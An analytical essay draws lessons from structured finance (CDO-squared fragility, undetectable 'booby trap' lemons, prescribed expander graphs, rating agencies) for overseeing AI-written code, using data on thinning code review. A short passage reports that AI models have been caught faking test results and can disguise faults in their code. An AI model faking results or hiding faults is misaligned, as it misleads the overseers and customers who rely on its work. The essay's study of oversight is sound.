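# Lessons from structured finance for overseeing artifacts more complex than their overseers

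## Products and programs that their overseers cannot evaluate

Structured finance is the practice of turning loans into securities that investors can trade. Banks pool loans made to households and companies, and investors buy claims on the borrowers' payments. In the decade before 2007, these claims became so complex that most of the people who bought, rated and regulated them did not work out their risks for themselves, and many could not have. US house prices then fell, borrowers defaulted, and securities with the highest credit rating lost much of their value. These losses helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

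AI systems now put people in a comparable position. They write computer code faster than engineers can read it, and some of their output is hard to check at any speed. Someone still has to approve, limit or rely on that output, and "overseer" here means anyone in that position, such as a regulator, buyer, auditor or code reviewer. Financial overseers spent decades approving things they did not fully understand, and they left a long record of the results. Few published works compare that record with the oversight of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) comes close, because it models its proposed audit reports on financial auditors' opinions and banks' validation reports. Most parallels between the two fields are therefore inferred from separate bodies of evidence, and they hold only as far as the mechanisms match.

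### From loans to a CDO-squared

Suppose a lender has made several thousand mortgage loans. It sells them to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the loans and keep their risk separate from the lender's accounts. The vehicle raises the purchase price by issuing securities and pays the holders from the borrowers' payments. If every security were an equal share of the pool of loans, each would carry the loans' average risk, and no investor would gain any safety.

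The gain comes from ranking the claims. The vehicle issues several classes of security, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. *Protecting Financial Markets* (Schwarcz, 2008) describes the usual rule as a waterfall, in which cash from the borrowers pays the senior tranche first and the junior tranches share what remains. The lowest tranche takes losses until it is worthless, then the next one up does, so the senior tranche loses money only after every tranche below it is worthless. This protection lets a rating agency give the senior tranche a better grade than the average loan in the pool deserves. Securities of this kind, whose payments are calculated under a contract from a pool of other assets, are called structured products.

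A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts divided into tranches. The pool may hold mortgages and company loans, but it may also hold tranches of earlier pools, a practice called re-securitization. A CDO backed by tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, point out that a CDO of mortgage-backed securities is in effect a CDO-squared too, since many of those securities are already tranches of a mortgage pool. Re-securitization is meant to create more highly rated securities from tranches that did not earn a high rating the first time.

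Lenders originate the loans. Wall Street banks assemble the pools, design the tranches and collect fees for both. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rate the tranches on the same letter scale they use for ordinary company bonds, and the issuer pays them. The buyers include banks, as well as investors whose own rules limit them to highly rated securities. Bank regulators set how much capital a bank must hold against what it buys, and before the crisis they tied that amount to the rating. To evaluate a CDO-squared directly, a regulator would have had to trace its payments through two or three sets of contracts down to the households at the bottom, and the rating made that work look unnecessary.

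### A worked example with two bonds

Coval and colleagues explain tranching with a pool of two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, if it defaults, nothing. Each bond defaults with probability 10%, independently of the other. The vehicle issues two $1 tranches against the pool. The junior tranche pays only if both bonds pay, so it defaults with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The senior tranche defaults only if both bonds default, which happens with probability 0.1² = 1%.

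The total expected loss is still 20 cents, with 19 cents on the junior tranche and 1 cent on the senior. But the senior tranche, which is half of the pool, is a tenth as likely to fail as either bond. With a third bond and a third tranche, the senior tranche fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the pool is safer than the bonds it is made from.

Coval and colleagues repeat the operation with two junior tranches from separate pools. The new senior tranche fails 3.6% of the time, although it is built entirely from claims that fail 19% of the time. The same arithmetic applied to two senior tranches gives a 0.01% chance of failure (0.01²). These results depend on the 10% default probability and on the assumption that defaults are independent, and the overseer has to take both on trust. The next table gives the probability of loss when one or the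 other is wrong.

| | Default 10%, independent | Default 20%, independent | Default 10%, bonds always default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Senior tranche of two bonds | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Senior tranche of two such senior tranches | 0.01% | 0.16% | 10% |

If *p* is the probability that a bond defaults, the senior tranche has risk *p*² and the senior tranche of the second round has risk *p*⁴. Each round squares the error in an analyst's estimate, so being wrong about *p* by a factor of two makes the calculated risk wrong by a factor of four after one round and sixteen after the second.

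Wrongly assuming that defaults are independent does even more damage. With a default correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both bonds default is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.2 raises the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 2.8%. At a correlation of 1, tranching does not reduce the risk at all, and in the two-round case the true risk is a thousand times the stated one. Correlation is also harder to estimate than *p*. An analyst can form a fair estimate of *p* by studying one borrower at a time. The agencies had always rated company bonds this way and had never needed to know how often borrowers default together.

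A figure of 0.16% was not small on the scale that investors used. Coval and colleagues reproduce Fitch's historical estimates for company bonds, in which annual default rates for the ten investment-grade ratings run from 0.02% at the top to 0.75% at the bottom. A sixteenfold error crosses most of that range.

### What happens in a realistic pool

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs to see whether the effect holds in something closer to a real product. Each CDO had a pool of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, which puts it just below investment grade, and returned half its face value if it defaulted. The correlation between defaults was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. The junior tranche took the first 6% of a pool's losses, the middle or "mezzanine" tranche took losses between 6% and 12%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then combined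 the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided it at the same points to make a CDO-squared.

Under the baseline assumptions, the senior tranche makes up 88% of each CDO and is rated AAA, the highest grade. The mezzanine tranche has a 2.07% chance of default and receives the lowest investment grade. A second round pools only these mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared, 94% of which is rated AAA. The results below show how the tranches' ratings change when one assumption at a time is changed (plus and minus signs omitted).

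| Tranche | Baseline | Default 7.5% | Default 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | below the scale | B | C |

When the default probability rises to 7.5%, a change that would barely move the grade of the underlying bonds, the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared drops from the top of the rating scale to the bottom of investment grade. At 10%, it loses half its expected payoff. The senior tranche holds up better, but it keeps its AAA rating only up to a default probability of 10%. At 12.5%, it falls into the B range, so an investor watching its rating would have had almost no warning.

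The ordinary CDO is far less fragile. When the default probability doubles to 10%, the rating of its senior tranche slips, but the expected payoff falls by only 0.01%, and the authors consider serious losses implausible "short of an economic catastrophe". In the simulation, the fragility comes from repeated tranching, where each layer takes the errors of the layer below as its input, rather than from tranching itself.

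Coval and colleagues chose their numbers to resemble typical products, not to match any actual market, so the exact grades mean little. They also set the correlation between pools at zero, which probably makes the CDO-squared look safer than it should, because pools of US mortgages all depended to some degree on US house prices.

They add that a rating measures how likely a loss is, but not whether it will come in a good year or a bad one. A large pool averages away individual bad luck, such as one borrower's illness or one company's fraud, but leaves the risk that the whole economy turns down. A senior tranche therefore fails mainly in a severe recession, when its owner's other investments are failing too. Two securities can deserve the same rating even though one defaults at random and the other only in the worst years.

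By mid-2007 the United States had 37,000 structured issues with the top rating. Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bonds. CDOs with other structured products in their pools grew from 2.6% of the total by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Quarterly issuance was $25–40 billion for most of 2005, peaked at about $100 billion around the turn of 2007, and fell below $5 billion in early 2008. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14% of those first rated AAA. Of 30 such tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had underwritten that year with AAA ratings, 27 fell to junk (below investment grade). An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98.35 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. These figures come from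 the survey by Coval and colleagues.

### Code that outruns its reviewers

Software has a similar approval problem. In most companies, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. This process relies on code taking longer to write than to read.

Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company's share at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before its coding tool appeared in February 2025, and states that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, a securities filing of November 2, 2026, puts the share for September at over 90%, and daily code per engineer in the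 third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but they are the right measure of how much there is to read.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck, and it already uses an automated reviewer, also Claude, to check every proposed code change. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai.

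The two-bond example is relevant to this arrangement, though extending it to code is an inference. Suppose an author makes a mistake in 10% of changes and a reviewer overlooks 10% of mistakes. If the two lapses are independent, 1% of changes go through with a fault. If the same blind spot causes both, the reviewer catches nothing and 10% of changes go through with a fault. Measuring the author's and reviewer's success rates separately does not reveal how correlated their errors are. Anthropic's retrospective test does not settle which case applies when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, because the company describes the bugs in that test as mistakes that its human engineers had missed in their own work.

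The most detailed evidence on what happens to human review comes from outside the laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which they submitted 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and they reached that target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The researchers compared each developer before and after adoption, and against colleagues in the same month. They estimate that the AI tools account for a factor of about 1.5, but cannot say what drove the rest of the increase.

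Reviewing did not keep pace. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

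Yet quality did not visibly suffer. Reversions, which engineers make when a change turns out badly, declined slightly as a share of all changes over the period. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review, which suggests that reviewers were not neglecting them.

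The paper presents this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers may have given AI the safer tasks. Counts of reversions and quick fixes also miss slow damage, such as code that works today but that nobody can maintain in two years, and defects that nobody has noticed. The unnoticed defects matter most for the comparison with finance. Coval and colleagues observe that structured products spread during years of steady growth and few defaults, which gave investors little reason to doubt them. A low reversion rate could likewise reassure overseers while defects go unnoticed.

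But the analogy is imperfect because engineers run their code every day and soon notice ordinary bugs, whereas a senior tranche pays in full until a year of losses larger than it was built to withstand. A record without failures is decent evidence that code has few common faults, but much weaker evidence that it has no security holes, since a hole does no harm until an attacker finds it.

Reviewers' attention has thinned in a similar way in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organizations that publish AI software, covering 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Among changes with no detected use of AI, the share that received a formal human review held at around 80%, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. For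 changes with traces of AI, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level. Among accounts that submit changes in bulk by automation, the share of changes with any human review dropped below 30%. The comment rates are roughly what one would expect if people wrote as many comments as before but spread them over two or three times as much code, so they do not mean that reviewers stopped caring.

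The authors therefore argue that the volume of AI work will defeat human oversight long before the failure researchers have been expecting first, an AI system whose work is too advanced for any expert to follow. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Three ways of not understanding

That argument distinguishes an overseer having too much to read from having something too hard to compute, two problems that people often confuse. The history of structured finance shows a third: the maker may withhold information. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another.

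**Too much to read.** Any competent engineer can understand a 61-line change, but the reviewers in the study by He and colleagues ran short of time, and so did many investors. Schwarcz argues that one reason investors chose badly, even though sellers had disclosed the risks, is that they did not read the documents carefully or digest them, and relied instead on the ratings and the bank that arranged the deal. He cites a plain warning in a March 2007 prospectus that a market for the securities might never develop, which could leave buyers unable to sell. Within the year, this happened to much of the market. Schwarcz also considers whether house prices fell further than any worst case a reasonable person would have planned for. If they did, closer reading would have helped less, because the people who wrote the documents had not imagined such a fall and could not have warned of it.

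Some products are too hard to evaluate even for an overseer with every document and ample time. With a CDO-squared, the difficulty is partly statistical. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so the default records were short, and the second round of tranching magnified any errors in the estimates. The difficulty is also partly mathematical. For certain structured products, computer scientists have linked the search for planted defects to problems that they believe no feasible computation can solve. With AI models, engineers can describe how they trained a model without being able to explain why it behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues propose examining researchers on their own work. They would require a thorough grasp of the design, the code and the process, but not of the root causes of the model's behavior, because nobody in the industry can explain those.

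**Withheld information.** Sometimes a product's maker has the information needed to evaluate it but doesn't share it. A lender who knows which loans are bad has an incentive to sell those and keep the good ones, and the buyer of a tranche cannot tell which kind it contains. AI developers have a similar advantage over outsiders. They use their strongest models internally before the public sees them, and Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that publishes measures of how well its staff understand what AI has written for them.

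AI also adds a source of concealment that structured finance did not have. A tranche is a contract, so only the people who made and sold it could hide its faults. A model that writes code can itself disguise the faults in its work, and researchers have caught models faking the results of tests they could not pass. An overseer may therefore need protection from concealment by both the developer and the developer's model. Even a fully candid company could pass on work that misleads both the company and its customers.

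Addressing one of the three difficulties can leave another in place or make it worse. Requiring a maker to disclose more reduces secrecy but gives overseers more to read. Hiring a specialist to read on everyone's behalf saves labor, but the specialist faces the same impossible calculation as the client and may be tempted to hide that. Banning elaborate designs makes the calculation easier but does not stop a seller from lying about the loans inside a simple one.

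Financial regulators tried most of these remedies, some before the crisis and others in response to it. They delegated the judgment to rating agencies, and after 2008 rewrote the rules that had made the ratings so powerful. They let banks measure risk with their own models. They gave easier treatment to products simple enough for a buyer to analyze, and considered requiring sellers to publish the payment rules as a program that a buyer could run. They capped how much a bank could borrow, regardless of what it bought with the money, and required the makers of structured products to keep a share of the losses. AI developers and lawmakers are now proposing or testing measures similar to several of these, including outside auditors, machine-checked proofs about code, thresholds on computing power, and insurance.

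## Defects that inspection cannot find

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a market in which a careful buyer cannot find the defects even though the seller discloses everything. Many proposals for supervising complex securities assume that the buyer could. In the paper's model, the seller publishes the full contents of every product, and the buyer knows exactly how likely each kind of loan is to default. The seller can still pack bad loans into some of the products, and if a common assumption in computer science holds, no feasible computation can distinguish the resulting pattern from chance. Better default estimates would have helped with the fragile CDO-squareds that Coval and colleagues simulated, but they cannot help here because the buyer's estimates are already right.

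### What a lemon costs

Economists call a defective item a "lemon" when buyers cannot tell it from a sound one. A shorter version of the paper, published in 2011 under the same title, uses the example of used cars. A working car is worth $1,000, a fifth of all cars are worthless, and only the sellers know which. A buyer will pay at most $800 for a car chosen at random. The owner of a good car will refuse that price unless she needs cash so badly that she values the car at $200 less than the buyer does. This $200 gap is the lemon cost, and the larger it is, the fewer good cars are sold.

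Tranching was supposed to shrink the lemon cost of loans. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a seller with private information does best to put all its loans in one pool, sell the senior tranche and keep the riskier junior one. The value of the senior tranche then depends little on what the seller knows. Keeping the junior tranche also signals that the pool is sound. In DeMarzo's model, the lemon cost approaches zero as the pool grows.

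Arora and colleagues replace the single pool with many, because a large bank has too many loans for one. The bank sells many products and decides which loans go into each.

### A seller with many products

The seller in the model has *N* asset classes, each with *C* assets. A class might be mortgages made in New Jersey to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each asset in a good class defaults independently with probability 1/2, while every asset in a lemon class defaults. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but the buyer knows only that the number of lemons is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2*n*, and so expects *n*.

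The seller uses these assets to build *M* products, each backed by *D* assets from *D* different classes. Every asset goes into exactly one product, so *MD* = *NC*. The simplest product, called a binary CDO, pays a fixed sum if defaults in its pool stay within a limit and nothing otherwise.

In a pool of 400 assets, all from good classes, the number of defaults behaves like the number of heads in 400 coin tosses, with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. In this example, the product fails if more than 230 assets default. That limit is three standard deviations above the average, so by the normal approximation a pool without lemons fails about 0.13% of the time. If 60 of the assets are replaced with lemons, all of which default, the other 340 add 170 defaults on average, and the expected total is 230. The product then fails about half the time, although 85% of its assets are as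 good as before. With 120 lemons, the average rises to 260 and failure is almost certain.

In a pool of *D* assets, chance moves the number of defaults by an amount proportional to √*D*, so the seller needs only about that many lemons to outweigh it. Their share of the pool shrinks as the pool grows, from 15% of a pool of 400 to 1.5% of a pool of 40,000. A small bloc can swing an election for the same reason if everyone else votes at random.

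A hypothetical market shows how a seller can profit by concentrating bad loans in some of its products. The market has 4,000 classes of 100 loans each, which the seller divides among 1,000 products of 400 loans. Eighty of the classes are lemons, containing 8,000 bad loans in total. If the seller spreads these evenly, each product gets eight and about four products fail. If the seller instead puts 60 into each of 133 products, more than 60 products fail. Arora and colleagues call the overloaded products a booby trap. The loans pay the same total in both cases, and the seller keeps whatever the products do not pay out, so each additional failure increases the seller's profit.

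### The search for a planted cluster

A buyer who can see the contents of every product might hope to notice the booby trap. Arora and colleagues represent the market as a graph, with one point for each class, one for each product, and a line from each product to every class it draws on. If the seller assigned the assets at random, the lines are random too. A booby trap appears as a dense subgraph, which is a group of products and a group of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce. Such a cluster is so unlikely in a random assignment that finding one would prove tampering, even if the buyer did not know which classes were lemons.

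With unlimited computing power, the buyer could check every set of classes that might be the lemons. There are about 10¹⁶⁹ ways to choose 80 classes from the invented market's 4,000, so a real buyer needs a shortcut. One exists because this trap is crude. Two rigged products share about 75 classes, since both draw heavily on the same 80 lemon classes, while two honest products share about 40, give or take 6. A computer could compare all 499,500 pairs of products in moments.

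A cleverer seller in a larger market would rig fewer products, which can keep the overall pattern within the range of ordinary coincidence. If there are many lemon classes, two rigged products can also each hold plenty of lemons while sharing few of them. Arora and colleagues review the known detection methods, including comparing pairs of products, counting small loops in the graph, and semidefinite programming, a more powerful optimization technique. They identify a range of trap sizes in which all the known methods fail and the trap still does damage. The largest trap that stays hidden has roughly *n*√(*M*/*N*) products, each with a number of extra lemons proportional to √*D*.

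The densest subgraph assumption is that, within this range, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random graph from one with a planted cluster appreciably better than guessing. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists treat this as the limit of what is feasible.

The paper uses this boundary to separate two quantities:

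- The lemon cost of a set of products is the difference between its expected payoff with no lemon classes and its expected payoff with 2*n* lemon classes placed as harmfully as possible.
- To define the cost of complexity, take two ways of building the products, one honest and one tampered, that no feasible computation can tell apart. The cost of complexity is the largest possible difference between their lemon costs.

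A buyer with unlimited computing power would reject tampered products and bear only the lemon cost that arises when sellers are honest. A real buyer cannot identify the tampered products to reject them, so must expect the lemon cost that arises with tampering. Arora and colleagues calculate both costs for several products, ignoring constant factors.

| Product | Lemon cost, honest assignment | Lemon cost, tampered assignment |
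|---|---|---|
| Loans sold without pooling | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDO | *n* × *N*/(*M*√*D*) | *n* × √(*N*/*M*) |
| Senior tranche of a CDO | *n* × *N*/(*MD*) | *n* × √(*N*/(*MD*)) |
| Binary CDO-squared | near 0 | *N*/4 |
| Senior tranche of a CDO-squared | near 0 | *n* × √(*N*/(*MD*)) |

The proportions of the invented market make the formulas easier to compare, although a trap in that market would be detectable. For the binary CDO, the lemon cost is 0.2*n* without tampering and 2*n* with it, so pooling the loans doubles the cost when it should have cut it by four-fifths. For the senior tranche, the costs are 0.01*n* and 0.1*n*. Tampering raises the cost tenfold in both cases, but the buyer of an ordinary senior tranche is still better off than someone who buys the loans directly, because one extra default can cost a tranche at most one unit, whereas it can wipe out a binary product entirely.

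The paper's most alarming claim, that derivatives can make the lemon problem worse than it would be without them, applies to products with a sharp cutoff. The paper argues that such products are still relevant because a small loss on a tranche can trigger a downgrade, a fall in price and lawsuits, which makes the tranche behave more like an all-or-nothing bet than its contract suggests.

A second layer of pooling turns a moderate difference between the honest and rigged portfolios into a nearly total one. For example, a CDO-squared might pool the 1,000 products above and fail if more than 35 of them do. The honest version, with about four expected failures, is practically safe, while the rigged version, with more than 60, is practically certain to fail. The buyer cannot tell which version is for sale. The *N*/4 in the table is the whole payoff of the product.

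Honest sellers also lose money, because buyers who cannot rule out a trap pay less. Arora and colleagues give the example of a seller who values a dollar of future payments at 90 cents and has lemons in 10% of its asset classes. As a share of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons, private information costs this seller 6.2% if it sells the loans directly and 1.0% if it can pool them all in one CDO. If it must sell many CDOs, it loses 2.3% when buyers can check for traps and 8.5% when they cannot. It would lose 9% by selling nothing. The inputs for the cases with many CDOs were chosen to show the mechanism, so the ranking matters more than the percentages.

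### Full disclosure and later evidence

More disclosure does not help, because every transaction is already public in the model. Less transparency would only make the buyer's search harder. An honest seller also has no obvious way to prove its honesty. A car dealer can offer a warranty, but computer scientists know of no short, checkable proof that an arbitrary graph contains no dense cluster.

In the simplest version of the model, every asset in a lemon class defaults, so the buyer can identify the lemon classes afterward and see where the seller put them. A contract could then impose a heavy fine for any cluster the buyer found. Arora and colleagues show how this evidence can become less clear. For example, good classes might have default rates anywhere between 20% and 80%, and lemon classes between 50% and 80%. The lemons are still worse on average, at 65% against 50%, but half of the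 good classes have default rates in the same range. If the products are also risky enough that many honest ones fail, the buyer can't identify the rigged products by their failure either.

This second result is weaker than the first. Its proof applies to a slightly different kind of random graph and rests on a different hardness assumption. The result also concerns locating the trap, so a buyer might be able to tell that something was wrong with the portfolio as a whole without being able to show a court which products the seller had rigged. Fining sellers is also difficult because they build pools under many constraints and may create a cluster without knowing it.

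### How far to trust the result

The conclusion depends on an unproved assumption about average cases. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from the Princeton research center CITP, describes the buyer's problem as NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a seller who plants a trap in a random assignment produces typical ones. In the comments, Barak confirms that the paper assumes more than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore not prove the paper's assumption.

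AI systems have since settled several old questions in complexity theory, so the assumption should be re-examined. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture among 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Later that month, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the least time that certain logic problems require. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. In November both companies published proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a longstanding "warmup" for the main conjecture. None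 of these results gives a method for finding planted clusters or proves that no such method exists.

Research on the planted clique problem, a close relative, is more informative. In this problem, the hidden cluster is a group of points that are all connected to one another. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the graph. It also notes that researchers have used this presumed hardness to argue that planted dense subgraphs are hard to detect. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (October 2026) still relies on a version of the planted clique assumption.

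But one source of support for this hardness has weakened. Researchers often argue that a problem of this type is hard by showing that a broad class of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials fails on it. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) offers this kind of evidence that small planted clusters are infeasible to locate. In July, Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) constructed a family of problems on which these methods fail but a simple, fast test succeeds. The examples show that the failure of low-degree methods is not enough to establish hardness, though they do not provide a fast algorithm for the planted dense subgraph problem.

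Published work therefore has not refuted the assumption, though support for it is somewhat weaker than before. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI laboratories are holding back major unpublished results in cryptography. Nobody has said that those results cover planted clusters, but they could be relevant because cryptographers have proposed basing encryption on this problem. A partial advance would reduce the danger without eliminating it. Arora and colleagues point out that better algorithms would shrink the traps a seller could hide, which would lower the lemon cost.

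Keith Irwin, a commenter on the CITP post, raised the more practical objection that the paper never calculates how long the search would take for CDOs actually sold. Exponential growth may not matter if the numbers are small, and a buyer might need only an approximate answer. Barak conceded that the authors had not studied actual products, but expected real complications to make the search harder. The authors also maintain that most of the effects are already significant when the numbers reach the thousands.

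The paper's own choice of parameters gives Irwin's objection some force. For the CDO-squared, it sets *D* at *N*^0.3 and *M* at *N*^0.8. With pools of 400 assets, this implies about 470 million asset classes and almost 9 million products, compared with the 37,000 top-rated US issues of mid-2007. A hidden trap may be possible in a much smaller market, but the theorem does not establish it. In practice, sellers may not have needed a market that large, because rating agencies, according to the paper, relied on simple simulations, which would miss traps that better algorithms could find.

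The model also works only if bad assets recur across products. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, observes that an individual mortgage does not usually appear in several CDOs, though a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, often does. For mortgages, the argument has to rely on classes of similar loans that turn out good or bad together. If the seller's private knowledge concerned single loans with nothing in common, the graph would contain no repeated pattern to hide or find.

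Nobody has measured the cost of complexity in market data. Arora and colleagues doubt that anyone easily could, since successful tampering would look like bad luck, and no public record exists of each firm's derivative trades. They mention Abacus, a product built on mortgages. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the investment bank Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against Abacus help select those mortgages. Two European banks lost almost $1 billion on it within months. The case shows that a seller may have a motive to choose bad assets. But the buyers did not know how Goldman had made the selection, so the case is not evidence of a pattern that computers could not detect.

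### A prescribed assignment

If the buyer cannot check the seller's graph, a regulator can take the choice of graph away from the seller. Requiring a random assignment could be one way to do this, but someone has to generate the randomness. Zuckerman considers deriving it from the current time by a fixed formula. A seller could then try different times, or different names for the assets, until the formula gave a profitable result.

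Zuckerman's solution is to publish one graph and require every seller to use it. Sellers may still place their assets, including lemons, on the graph however they like. The buyer only has to check that the products match the published graph, which is simple. Testing an arbitrary graph for dense clusters may be infeasible, but mathematicians know how to construct graphs that provably have none.

This works because of a property called unique-neighbor expansion. Suppose each of *N* assets appears in *k* products and ℓ of the assets are lemons. The graph linking assets to products is a unique-neighbor expander with shortfall Δ if, for every set of *s* ≤ ℓ assets, at least (*k* − Δ)*s* products contain exactly one member of the set. If *k* is 100 and Δ is 10, then whichever assets are lemons, at least 90% of the places they occupy are in products with no other lemon, which leaves the seller at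 most 10% to concentrate.

Zuckerman states the goal in terms of how much the placement of lemons can matter. Consider the tranche that receives a pool's payments between the amounts *a* and *b*, and let *T*(*L*) be the total expected value of that tranche across all *M* products when the set *L* of assets are lemons. The products are pseudorandom for ℓ lemons, with error ε, if

|*T*(*L*) − *T*(*L*′)| ≤ ε*M*(*b* − *a*)

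for any two sets *L* and *L*′ of ℓ assets. The quantity *M*(*b* − *a*) is the most that these tranches could pay in total, so ε is the share of it that a seller could remove by choosing the worst placement over the best.

If δ is the difference in expected value between a good asset and a lemon, an expander guarantees that

ε ≤ Δℓδ / (*M*(*b* − *a*)).

Without the expander, the best general bound has *k* in place of Δ, since each lemon can reduce the value of each of its *k* products by up to δ. In the example with *k* = 100 and Δ = 10, the prescribed graph lowers the bound by 90%. The proof counts products to show that any two placements of ℓ lemons produce nearly the same number with exactly one lemon, so those products largely cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other.

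This guarantee needs no assumption about what computers can do, and it holds in a more realistic model than the one with coin-flip assets. Zuckerman lets defaults depend on shared factors such as the housing market, allows lemons to have some value, and covers every tranche, whereas Arora and colleagues analyze only the senior ones.

However, the guarantee applies only when the number of lemons multiplied by *k* is smaller than the number of products. The invented market is far from meeting this condition, since 80 × 100 = 8,000 and it has only 1,000 products. The explicit graphs that Zuckerman builds are also efficient only at enormous sizes. For a million assets and a million products, his general formula improves on the trivial bound only when there is at most one lemon. He leaves CDO-squareds, where hidden traps do the most damage, as an open problem.

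A regulator could accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a graph that works at ordinary sizes. Zuckerman notes that most graphs are excellent expanders, although nobody can efficiently certify a given one. Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted public authority could supply the random choices. The buyer would then have to trust the draw but would not have to search the resulting graph. In the invented market, a seller who had to use such a graph could still fill one product with lemons by assigning lemon classes to 60 of its places. But two products have only about 40 classes in common, so the seller could fill only a handful of products, compared with 133 when it chose the graph itself.

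Even a perfect graph controls only where the lemons are placed. If every asset is a lemon, placement makes no difference, so the error is zero even though the portfolio is bad. Zuckerman therefore divides the lemon cost into an unavoidable part, which an honest seller would also impose, and the extra cost of dishonest placement. The prescribed graph limits the extra cost, but buyers still need some other protection against the unavoidable part.

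Restricting how something is built can succeed where inspecting it fails. An inspector has to deal with whatever design the seller chooses, including one made to defeat inspection, whereas a rule-maker can require a design that is easy to reason about and then check only that sellers have followed it. Arora and colleagues propose a different restriction with the same aim. They would replace the simple count of defaults with a payment formula that a few lemons could not sway, so a seller could manipulate it only with a cluster of lemons large enough for known algorithms to find. Both approaches limit sellers' freedom to tailor products, as do the design rules that regulators have adopted. Theoretical work also shows that hidden flaws in trained AI models can be undetectable by any feasible test, which suggests that overseers of AI may need some control over how developers build a model.

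## How regulators delegated judgment to rating agencies

Before the crisis, financial regulators neither prescribed how sellers assembled their pools nor searched the pools for bad loans. They looked up the rating.

### From railroad bonds to bank capital

John Moody published the first securities ratings in 1909, in a book about US railroad bonds. Such ratings were only advice until 1931, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. That year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, let a bank carry a publicly traded bond at book value only if it was rated BBB or better. The bank had to mark down any lower-rated bond. In 1951 insurance regulators began to require more capital against lower-rated bonds.

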